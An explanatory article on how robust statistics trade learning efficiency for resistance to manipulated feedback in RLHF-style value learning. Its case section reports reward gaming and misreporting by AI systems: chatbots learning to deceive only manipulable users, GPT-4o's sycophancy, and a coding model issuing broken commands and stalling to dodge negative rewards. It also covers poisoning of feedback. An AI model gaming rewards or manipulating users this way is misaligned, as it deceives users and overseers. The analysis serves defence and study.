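# The cost in learning efficiency of making value learners resistant to manipulation

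## Learning values from feedback, and how to count what it costs

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their feedback and acts on the result. For example, nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers collect judgements from raters, meaning any people or accounts that supply feedback, and train the chatbot to produce answers that raters would approve of. The results depend on the quality of the feedback, but a rater can lie, one person can run a thousand accounts, and the system itself can learn to win approval it has not earned. Defences against these problems may require extra data, leave honest feedback unused, or produce a worse result for the people the system serves. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have quantified many of these effects, often in work older than chatbots.

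### From comparisons to a policy

The standard technique for learning values from feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) break it into three steps: collect feedback on examples of the system's behaviour, fit a model that predicts the feedback, and train the system to score well on that model. They trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices.

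The present form of the technique owes most to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Raters could also call a tie or decline to compare. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them, and the comparisons were just as useful for training the system. Each answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

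To get from choices to numbers, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every output a hidden score, the reward *r*, and makes the chance that a rater picks output A over output B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(\text{rater picks A over B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, raters should pick A about 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 they should pick A about 95% of the time, and with no gap, 50%. The gap can also be estimated from raters' choices. If they picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is about 1. Chess ratings work the same way, with wins in place of preferences. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and a developer has to set the zero point by convention.

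No one can compare every possible pair of outputs, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward for an output. They adjust it to make the choices raters made as probable as possible under the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The data for the reward model covered some 33,000 prompts.

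The last step trains the policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do or say, to earn a high predicted reward. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained hard enough against a reward model begins to exploit its mistakes. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. But the 31,000 prompts in this last step carried no human labels, so no rater could correct a false judgement in the reward model before it affected the policy.

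### Honest error and manipulation

Honest raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by predicting the probability of each choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other.

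Errors of this sort do little harm because they are independent of one another and of the question. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer short answers to long ones, and that a tenth of all responses are random, with either answer equally likely. The observed share preferring short answers will then approach 59%. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it, and needs about a quarter more comparisons to reach the same precision as without the errors. But honest mistakes are not always independent. Casper and colleagues point out that they can run in the same direction across many raters, for instance when instructions about forbidden content lead them all to favour evasive answers.

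Manipulation breaks the independence on purpose, or through the pressure of training, and it does so in four ways.

The simplest form of manipulation is false labelling, in which a rater, or someone else with access to the data, reports judgements chosen to steer the system. Unlike a careless rater, who errs equally often in both directions, a manipulator chooses the direction of the errors and can concentrate them on the comparisons that matter most. Theorists usually describe the threat by the contamination fraction ε, the share of the feedback that the adversary controls.

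An attacker with a thousand fake accounts can repeat the same error a thousand times, so the errors don't partly cancel as they would among a thousand honest people. In 2008, Resnick and Sami studied this problem in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, focusing on sites that recommend books, films and articles, where a high rating is worth money to somebody. When accounts are easy to create, a few dishonest people can supply a large share of the feedback, so assuming that most people are honest offers little protection.

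A strategic misreporter has a real preference and a legitimate claim to have it counted, but exaggerates or distorts it to pull the outcome closer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic misreporting from sabotage. A strategic rater lies only when it helps them. A developer can therefore hope to remove the motive by choosing a strategyproof learning rule, under which no rater can gain by misreporting, but no rule will stop honest raters from making accidental mistakes.

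In the remaining case, the learner shapes the feedback it receives, even though every rater may be sincere. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users and found that even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to target them and behaved normally with the rest. Honest rater error stays roughly constant during training, but the error caused by manipulation can grow because training rewards the behavior that produces it.

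### Cases from deployed systems

The best-documented case involves no attacker. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

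The checks before release did not stop it. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

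OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is evidence that user feedback was one cause among several. The user trial is perhaps more instructive, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, the same kind of approval that had helped distort the training. More data of that kind would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

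A more recent case, from March 2026, comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. The team had been discarding any example in which Composer issued a broken command to one of its tools. A discarded example could never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The team fixed the first fault by counting broken commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. Models have long learned shortcuts like these in simulated training, but AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) singled out this case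 because it arose in production, with real users. The case also matters here because discarding suspect data is among the most natural defences against bad feedback, and Composer exploited the rule for discarding it.

A faulty reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting it was designed for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for one optional personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality as in samples with it. The fault was in OpenAI's own reward, not in user feedback, but the spread suggests why a small contaminated portion of the data can affect all users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that malicious feedback from an ordinary user can also change a model's behaviour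 for everyone who uses it.

### Measures of efficiency

Sample complexity is the number of pieces of feedback a method needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. If 60% of raters prefer short answers, a developer needs about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 1,025 honest votes to estimate that share to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of votes needed.

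A method's relative efficiency is the fraction of its data that the best method would need to reach the same accuracy. A method with 64% efficiency needs 1/0.64 times as much data as the best one, or about 1,600 votes if the best method needs 1,025.

Both measures suit a learner that gathers its data first and acts afterwards. A learner that acts while it learns is usually judged by its regret, which is the difference between the total reward it earned and the total that the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over the same decisions. If a chatbot collects 640 approvals over 1,000 answers, and the best single style of answer would have collected 700, its regret is 60. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

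When some users lie, regret has to be adjusted because the losses they report are meaningless. In the doctoral dissertation *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, Christiano counts only the losses of honest users. Christiano calls an algorithm manipulation-resistant if those users lose little more in total than they would have under the single best strategy for all of them, even though the algorithm never learns for certain who they are. Resnick and Sami separate two losses that regret adds together: the harm from believing false ratings and the waste from ignoring good ones. They cap the harm first, because they think attackers have no reason to attack when they can do little damage, and then ask how much waste the cap requires.

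### Four forms of cost

Making a value learner resistant to manipulation can multiply the data it needs, keep its error above some minimum, make it discard honest information, or lead to a worse outcome even with unlimited data. The developer with the 60% majority for short answers could face any of these problems.

In the simplest case, robustness multiplies the number of votes needed. If the developer switches to a robust method with 64% efficiency, that number rises from 1,025 to 1,600, even if every rater is honest. The developer can make up for this by buying more votes, since with enough of them the estimate still comes as close to 60% as anyone likes.

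An error floor, by contrast, remains however many votes the developer collects. Suppose an adversary may control up to a tenth of the votes, and the developer sees 54% for short answers. That tally could arise if 60% of the honest raters favour short answers and every false vote went the other way, or if only about 49% do and every false vote went to short answers. No method can therefore guarantee an error below about five and a half points, and even with a million more votes from the same source, the developer could not tell which style most honest raters prefer. The floor falls only if the contaminated share shrinks or the developer has some outside knowledge about who is lying.

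Suppose the developer guards against fake accounts by ignoring the first 20 votes from every account. An honest rater who casts 500 votes loses 4% of them, one who casts 25 loses 80%, and one who casts ten loses them all. No single multiple describes this loss, because it depends on how many votes each rater casts. Resnick and Sami proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any system that limits the total damage from *n* fake identities to an amount *c* must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine rater on the order of log(*n*/*c*). This amount grows slowly with *n*. With *c* fixed at 1, guarding against a million fakes means discarding about twice as much as guarding against a thousand, but if the supply of fakes is unlimited, the system has to discard everything.

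The last kind of loss remains even when the developer knows exactly which style of answer each rater prefers. Suppose everyone must receive the same style. The 60% of raters who like short answers gain 1 point of satisfaction from getting them, while the other 40% badly need long ones and gain 10 points. Long answers give an average of 4 points per rater and short answers 0.6. If the developer asks how strongly raters feel and weighs the replies, every rater has a reason to exaggerate. Counting each rater's vote equally removes that incentive, since with two options no rater can gain by voting against their own preference, but it selects short answers and permanently loses 3.4 points per rater. The problem persists with more options and richer policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method of learning from raters is guaranteed to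 reach the best policy, even with infinitely many samples.

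## What robust estimators cost when no one is cheating

A robust method usually needs more data than the best method even when every rater is honest. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared the extra data to the premium on a householder's fire insurance, which is due every year whether or not there is a fire. The householder also wants to know how much the policy would pay after a fire. Anscombe was writing about scientific measurements. In the comparison, the policy is a rule for discarding readings that lie far from the rest, and the fire is a misread instrument or a copying error.

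Scientists had argued for more than a century about rules for rejecting outlying observations. The astronomer Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the others. In 1884, Wright advised anyone processing other people's readings to drop those more than 3.37 standard deviations from the average. Only about one good reading in a thousand lies that far out, so he expected the rule to do little damage. Anscombe complained that later authors treated these rules as significance tests and chose rejection rates that nobody had justified. A chemist who discards a wild reading already believes that wild readings occur, and needs to know how the rule affects the final estimate.

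Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) when every reading is good. The protection is the reduction in mean squared error when some readings are bad. Variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a developer can make up for a 2% premium by collecting 2% more data. An estimator with that premium has a relative efficiency of 1/1.02, or about 98%.

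Suppose that raters each score one chatbot answer, and a learner estimates the centre of the honest scores, which follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its centre at 60 and a standard deviation σ of 10 points. One robust rule discards scores more than 3.14σ, or about 31 points, from the average. By Anscombe's approximation, this rule raises the variance of the estimate by 2% in a large sample when every score is honest. It discards roughly 17 honest scores in 10,000. If a liar adds 51 points to an honest score, the rule misses it about one time in fifty. If the liar adds 31 points, the rule misses it half the time, and if the liar adds 20, about seven times in eight.

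The rule also has to discard scores one at a time. If one of 100 raters types 10,000, the average rises to about 159, which leaves every honest score some 100 points away from it. A rule that discards all distant scores at once would then discard every score. Anscombe's version removes only the most distant score, recomputes the average and repeats. Anscombe also assumed that bad readings occur independently, which is reasonable for copying errors but false when one person owns a thousand accounts.

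### Contamination, breakdown and influence

Four years later, Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), gave the subject its standard model of bad data:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

Here Φ is the normal distribution of honest scores, *H* is an unknown distribution of false ones, and ε is the contamination fraction. Each score comes from Φ with probability 1 − ε and from *H* otherwise. *H* can describe typing errors as well as lies, but in this model chance determines which scores are false. An adversary who reads all the scores before choosing which to replace is more dangerous, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) treats such adaptive contamination as a separate model.

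There are two standard measures of how well an estimate *T* withstands contamination. The breakdown point is the smallest share of false data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For a data set *X* of *n* scores,

$$\varepsilon^*(T,X) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'_m} \left|T(X'_m) - T(X)\right| = \infty \right\}$$

where *X'ₘ* runs over every data set that an adversary could make by replacing *m* of the scores. One false score is enough to ruin a mean, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The median, the middle score, withstands anything short of half. Half is also the limit for any estimate that rises by 5 when every score rises by 5, as *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes. An adversary who controls half the scores can copy the honest half and add a million to each copy, and nothing in the data then distinguishes the copies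 from the originals.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a chosen point *x*:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

where δₓ puts all its probability on the single score *x*. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes it as roughly the effect of one additional observation at *x*. In a sample of *n*, one liar who reports *x* moves the estimate by about IF(*x*)/*n*. For the mean, the influence function is *x* − μ, where μ is the true centre, and it grows without limit as the lie grows.

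### Four ways to average the same scores

On honest normal scores the mean is the best estimate there is, with a variance of σ²/*n*. The median's variance takes two steps to derive. Consider first the share of scores that fall below the true centre. It should be one half, but in a sample of *n* it varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), as the share of heads does in *n* tosses of a coin. This error in the share then becomes an error in the score. Where scores are dense, a small move along the scale passes many of them, so the error in the median is the error in the share divided by the density *f*(μ) at the centre. For a normal distribution, that density is 1/(σ√(2π)). Hence

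$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{1}{4n f(\mu)^2} = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{relative efficiency} = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\pi\sigma^2/2n} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

The median therefore needs π/2, or 1.57, times as much data as the mean, because it uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 61 and 85, both above the middle, count equally.

A trimmed mean compromises by dropping a fixed share of the scores at each end, here 10%, and averaging the rest. Huber's estimator keeps every score but limits its pull. Instead of minimising the sum of squared distances to the scores, as the mean does, it minimises a sum of penalties ρ(*t*), where *t* is the distance in standard deviations:

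$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 t^2 & |t| < k \\ k|t| - \tfrac12 k^2 & |t| \ge k \end{cases}$$

A score within *k* standard deviations of the estimate influences it in proportion to its distance, and a score further out has only as much influence as one exactly *k* standard deviations away. An infinite *k* gives the mean, and as *k* shrinks to zero the estimate becomes the median. The usual choice is *k* = 1.345, because it gives 95% efficiency on normal data. With the numbers above, a rater who types 1,000 has the same influence as one who types about 73.

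The table compares the four estimates. The second column gives the number of honest scores needed to locate the centre to within one point with 95% confidence, and the third gives the effect of one rater in 100 entering a score of 1,000.

| Estimate | Efficiency, all honest | Scores needed | Shift from one liar in 100 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 384 | 9.4 points, and more for a bigger lie | 0 |
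| Median | 64% | 603 | 0.13 points | 50% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 94% | 407 | 0.16 points | 10% |
| Huber, *k* = 1.345 | 95% | 404 | 0.16 points | 50% |

The three robust estimates would shift by the same amount if the liar typed a million. That shift is also small compared with ordinary sampling error, which is about one point for the mean of 100 honest scores. The mean looks less fragile if the form accepts only scores from 0 to 100. A liar who types 100 in place of 60 then moves it by only 0.4 points. Yes-or-no votes have no extreme values, so there is nothing to trim or clip. When answers are limited in these ways, the threat comes from many liars who agree with one another.

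Huber chose the shape of ρ because it gives the estimator the smallest worst-case variance when *H* can be any symmetric distribution, with *k* depending on ε. The value 1.345 is optimal for a contamination fraction of about 6%. At that level, the variance never exceeds σ²/*n* by more than about 29%, whereas the mean's variance has no limit. This is considerable protection for a 5% increase in variance when there is no contamination. It depends on symmetry, though, and a person who wants to raise a score has no reason to match false high scores with equally many false low ones.

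### When honest data are not normal

All these efficiency losses were calculated on the assumption that honest scores follow the normal distribution exactly. Hampel doubted that real measurements ever do. Even careful series of observations tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and the mean is only 80% to 93% efficient on distributions that fit them better. Hampel also collected estimates of how often ordinary data contain gross errors and concluded that 5% to 10% was typical.

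A small fraction of unusually noisy observations can make the median more efficient than the mean. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, considers data in which some observations have the right centre but three times the usual standard deviation. The median is as efficient as the mean when these make up about 10% of the data. If they have five times the usual standard deviation, 2.6% is enough. Honest raters can produce such observations, since some may use more of the scale than others.

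In Hampel's example with real data, ten patients tried two sleeping drugs. The difference in extra sleep between the drugs ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 hours for nine patients and was 4.6 hours for the tenth. The mean difference was 1.58 hours, the 10% trimmed mean was 1.40, and the median was 1.30. Textbooks had reprinted these numbers for decades as an example of normal data. But the 95% confidence interval around a 20% trimmed mean was only about half as long as the interval around the ordinary mean, so an analyst who used the mean would have gained precision by switching to the robust estimator.

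Rejection rules like Anscombe's do less well here. In simulations that Hampel reports, they matched the best robust estimators when the bad values were far from the good ones, but were considerably worse when the data had somewhat more values in the flanks of the distribution, where a sharp line between good and bad is artificial.

### The least that a limit on influence can cost

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that no single rater can move the estimate by more than *c*/*n*. Some efficiency has to go, and Hampel worked out the least possible amount. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average square of its influence function, divided by *n*. The problem is therefore to

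$$\text{minimise } \int \mathrm{IF}(x)^2 \, dF(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathrm{IF}(x)| \le c \ \text{ for all } x$$

among estimates that find the right answer when the model is true. Nagy gives a full proof of the solution, known as Hampel's lemma. It starts from the score function, the derivative of the logarithm of the honest density with respect to the quantity of interest. Without a limit on influence, the best estimate has an influence function proportional to the score function. With one, the solution is

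$$\psi(x) = \big[s(x) - a\big]_{-b}^{\,b}$$

where *s* is the score function, the brackets clip everything outside the range from −*b* to *b*, the constant *a* makes the average of ψ zero, and *b* depends on *c*. No other shape does as well, apart from multiples of this one. For normal data the score function is a straight line through the centre, and clipping a straight line gives Huber's estimator. More recent work keeps the same form: in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026), where each observation is itself a whole distribution, the influence function is again a clipped quantity divided by a slope.

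The lemma gives the highest efficiency an estimate can reach under a given limit on each rater's influence. On normal data, the tightest possible limit is 1.25σ/*n*, which only the median's influence function achieves, at 64% efficiency. Relaxing the limit to 1.46σ/*n* raises the best possible efficiency to 90%, and 1.64σ/*n* allows 95%. Further gains require larger increases in the limit, since 99% efficiency requires 2.10σ/*n* and 100% requires having no limit. Moving from the mean to Huber's estimator therefore puts a firm limit on each rater's influence with very little loss of efficiency, but going on to the median loses a lot of efficiency for a slightly tighter limit.

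The 10% trimmed mean is on the same list. On normal data it has the same influence function as Huber's estimator with *k* = 1.28, so no estimate with the same limit on influence is more efficient. But its breakdown point is 10%, compared with 50% for Huber's estimator. The lemma gives the efficiency lost by limiting a single liar's influence, but not how many liars an estimate can withstand.

### High breakdown without low efficiency

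Huber's estimator, listed in the table, has a breakdown point of 50% and 95% efficiency, so it can withstand nearly 50% false data without wasting much of the honest data. But it finds only a single centre. A trade-off between resistance and efficiency is more plausible in regression, where the learner fits a function that predicts scores from features such as an answer's length or politeness. Fitting a reward model is a problem of this kind.

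In regression, the harm a false score can do depends on which answer it is attached to as well as how large it is. If only one answer in the data runs to 5,000 words, the rater who scores it largely determines the fitted effect of length. The fitted line passes close to that score, so clipping large distances from the line does not help. Croux and colleagues note that, for this reason, Huber-type estimators do not have a high breakdown point in regression, even in versions designed to limit the influence of unusual cases.

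S-estimators, which Rousseeuw and Yohai introduced in 1984, do reach a breakdown point of 50%. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) sets out the version for a single centre. For each candidate centre, the learner measures the spread of the scores around it, using a penalty that stops growing beyond a certain distance, and then picks the candidate with the smallest spread. Distant scores all receive the same penalty, so making them more extreme does not move the estimate. With the common bisquare penalty, a 50% breakdown point requires a cutoff of 1.548 standard deviations. About 12% of honest normal scores lie beyond it and receive no weight, and a score one standard deviation out receives only about a third of full weight. Efficiency is therefore about 29%, so the learner needs about 1,340 scores where the mean needed 384. A wider cutoff would recover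 efficiency but lower the breakdown point. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* describes this trade-off as forced, because one tuning constant controls both.

The way out is to use two constants. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, proposed a procedure in three stages, known as MM-estimation:

1. Fit the function with a method that has a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimator, however inefficient it is.
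2. Estimate the spread of the errors around that first fit, again robustly, and hold it fixed.
3. Starting from the first fit, find a nearby solution with a more generous penalty, which still gives no weight to scores that are very far away.

The first two stages locate the honest majority and set what counts as far from it, which gives a breakdown point of 50%. The last stage determines the efficiency. With a bisquare cutoff of 4.685 standard deviations, an honest score one standard deviation from the center keeps 91% of its weight, and efficiency on normal data rises to 95%. The number of scores needed falls from 1,340 to about 404.

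Even the remaining 5% is not strictly necessary. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, constructed an estimator that is fully efficient in large samples if the model is true and also robust to small departures from it. The learner first smooths the observed scores into a density *g*. It then chooses the model density *f*, here a bell curve with an adjustable centre θ, that minimises the squared Hellinger distance:

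$$\int \left(\sqrt{f_\theta(x)} - \sqrt{g(x)}\right)^2 dx$$

Expanding the square shows that this is the same as maximising the overlap ∫√(*f*·*g*). A liar who types 1,000 adds a small bump to *g* where every plausible bell curve is almost zero. The bump therefore adds almost nothing to the overlap, whether it is at 1,000 or 10,000.

This is compatible with Hampel's lemma, even though a fully efficient estimate must have the same unbounded influence function as the mean on normal data. The influence function describes contamination whose share shrinks to zero while the lie stays fixed. For any real share of false data, however small, that approximation fails if the lie is distant enough. In *Efficiency Versus Robustness* (1994), Lindsay concluded that the influence function is a poor guide to estimators of this type. Lindsay showed that their trade-off between efficiency and robustness appears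 at the second order, in corrections that fade faster than the main sampling error as data accumulate, and also proved a 50% breakdown result.

There are other cases like Beran's. Nagy describes the normal-scores estimator, which is based on ranks and is fully efficient on normal data. Its influence is unlimited, but its breakdown point is about 24%. The best weighted average of ordered observations for the logistic distribution has limited influence but a breakdown point of zero. So a loss of efficiency that is unavoidable under one measure of robustness may disappear under another.

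### What the better estimators still cost

Anscombe noted that if a method takes a lot of computation, the premium should include it. The mean requires one pass through the data. An S-estimate requires a search, because the measure of spread can have many local minima, and MM-estimation uses the same search as its first stage. A common method fits the function to small random subsets of the data, in the hope that one of them contains no false data. If half the data are false and the function has 10 adjustable parameters, about one in 1,000 subsets of 10 data points will qualify. With 30 parameters, about one in a billion will, and reward models have millions of parameters or more. Beran's estimator needs a smoothed density instead, and the amount of data needed to estimate a density also grows very quickly with the number of features.

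A second drawback is that the estimator depends on the model. Beran's guarantee covers distributions that are close to the model in Hellinger distance, and *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* acknowledges the objection that this leaves out rounding. When raters give whole-number scores, the distribution of those scores is at the maximum Hellinger distance from any smooth bell curve, and the estimator works only because the learner smooths the scores first.

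The model can also be wrong about what the learner should estimate. Suppose that 92% of raters give honest scores around 60, as before, while the other 8% honestly score the answer 0 because following it would injure them. The mean is 55.2, the 10% trimmed mean about 58.5 and the median 58.9. An MM-estimate gives the zeros no weight and stays close to 60. If the learner wants the average judgement of everyone affected, only the mean estimates it correctly, and more honest data will not correct the other estimates. Anscombe made the same point about farm yields, noting that someone who wants to know the output of a field needs the mean yield, not the median. Robust estimators describe the bulk of the data, so they suit a learner whose honest raters differ only by noise, but they can give little or no weight to a minority whose honest judgements are far from the rest.

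An estimator that is more efficient on honest data can have a larger error when some of the data are false. Huber proved that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimate that shifts along with the data. If 10% of the scores are false and the learner knows σ, an adversary can move the median by at most 1.4 points in the running example, Huber's estimator by 1.8, and an MM-estimate by about 2.0. The adversary moves the MM-estimate most by entering scores of about 83, which an honest rater might also give, while scores of 1,000 have no effect. The same scores of 83 would move the plain mean by 2.3 points, so the MM-estimate prevents little of the harm from moderate lies.

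This bias does not shrink as data accumulate, so it can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Fraiman and colleagues simulated samples in which some readings sat four standard deviations above the centre, equivalent to false scores of 100 here. They computed the usual 95% confidence interval around Huber's estimate with *k* = 1.345. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20 readings but only 39% of the time for samples of 200, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong value.

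## The error that more data cannot remove

In the simulations by Fraiman and colleagues, the false readings lay so far from the rest that a different estimator could have avoided most of the bias. An adversary who chooses false scores more carefully can cause an error that no estimator can avoid, even with unlimited data.

### Two truths that produce the same data

In the running example, honest scores for a chatbot answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Let an adversary supply 10% of the scores, and suppose the true centre is either 58.6 or 61.4. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the standard argument that no method can tell which:

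1. Draw both bell curves. The curve centred on 61.4 is higher at every score above 60, and the curve centred on 58.6 is higher at every score below 60.
2. If the true centre is 58.6, the adversary adds false scores above 60, just enough to fill the gap between the lower curve and the higher one. If it is 61.4, the adversary fills the mirror-image gap below 60.
3. Either way, the combined scores follow the same distribution, which is proportional to whichever curve is higher at each point.
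4. Any data set is therefore equally likely under both truths. An estimate of 60 is wrong by 1.4 points in either case, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 1.4 in one of them.

In symbols, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two honest densities and *H*₁ and *H*₂ the two distributions of false scores, then

$$(1-\varepsilon)p_1 + \varepsilon H_1 = (1-\varepsilon)\max(p_1,p_2) = (1-\varepsilon)p_2 + \varepsilon H_2$$

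The adversary has enough false scores to do this if the total variation distance between the two honest distributions is small enough. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, put the limit at ε/(1 − ε), or one ninth when ε is 0.1. Two bell curves are that far apart when their centres differ by 0.28 standard deviations, which gives the 2.8 points between 58.6 and 61.4.

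When the true centre is 58.6, the false scores in this attack are most common around 70, and about 99% of them lie between 60 and 90. An honest rater could have given any of them, so a rejection rule cannot separate them from honest scores.

### Why 80 ratings are nearly enough

At 10% contamination, the median's worst bias is also 1.4 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, the smallest this argument allows. Its sampling error on honest scores is about 12.5/√*n* points, which falls to 1.4 at about 80 ratings. The typical total error is then about 2.0 points. Ten times as many ratings reduce it to 1.5, and a hundred times as many to 1.4.

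The table shows about how many ratings the median needs to reach a given typical (root-mean-square) error. It leaves out a small increase in sampling error that the false scores also cause.

| Typical error wanted | Ratings needed, all honest | Ratings needed, 10% false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 17 | 22 |
| 2 points | 39 | 77 |
| 1.5 points | 70 | 530 |
| 1 point | 157 | No number is enough |

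When a constant share of the data is false, the number of extra samples that robustness requires depends on the target error. It is modest when the target is well above the error floor and grows quickly as the target approaches the floor. No amount of data is enough to reach a target below it.

After the first 80 ratings, a developer gains more by reducing the share of false scores than by collecting more ratings from the same mixture. At 1% contamination, the floor drops to 0.13 points, and sampling error stays above it until about 9,800 ratings. The floor rises slowly but without limit as the share of false scores approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median still has the best possible rate in this range, and even at 49% contamination its worst bias is about 21 points. If most scores are false, the learner needs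 outside help, such as a small set of trusted data.

Chen and colleagues proved the general result for a normal mean with *d* components, each with standard deviation σ. Up to constant factors, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \varepsilon\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the second is the floor. While the first is larger, false data barely affect the achievable rate, so the best method can tolerate roughly √(*nd*) false ratings. For a single score, that is about 10 false ratings in 100, but only 100 in 10,000. A developer who collects a hundred times as much data therefore has to cut the share of false ratings to a tenth to get the full benefit.

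### What raises or lowers the floor

These figures assume that the honest scores are known to follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that their standard deviation is known only to be at most 10, and that the learner receives 90% of its scores at 60 and 10% at 93. The high scores could come from honest raters who loved the answer, in which case the true mean is 63.3, or from liars, in which case it is 60. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that for distributions limited only by their spread, the floor is of order σ√ε instead of σε. Cutting contamination from 10% to 1% then lowers the floor by a factor of about three, compared with about ten for a bell curve.

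The floor also depends on what the adversary can do. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies an adversary who can delete honest ratings but cannot add false ones. Each rating is deleted with a probability of up to ε that depends on its value. An example could be a platform that loses some of its complaints. More data does help in this case. If two bell curves have different centres, the ratio between their heights grows without limit far from the middle, while the adversary can reduce the number of scores at any point by only a tenth. Extreme scores therefore reveal the true centre, but they are rare, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the contamination to the target error. In the running example, where ε = 0.1, the exponential factor in the paper's bound is about 85 for an error of half a point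 and about 230,000 for 0.3 points.

The error floor can also disappear when the adversary chooses where false scores are centred but cannot control their random noise. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives a method whose error shrinks to zero in this case, even when a constant share of the data is false. But for normally distributed noise, the paper's bound on the number of samples again grows exponentially as the target error shrinks. A person who types in a false score controls the whole score, including any noise, so neither result helps much against deliberate lies.

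### Many values at once

Suppose each rater scores an answer on 100 qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and honest scores on each vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. The learner must estimate all 100 true centres, and its error is the straight-line distance between its estimate and the truth.

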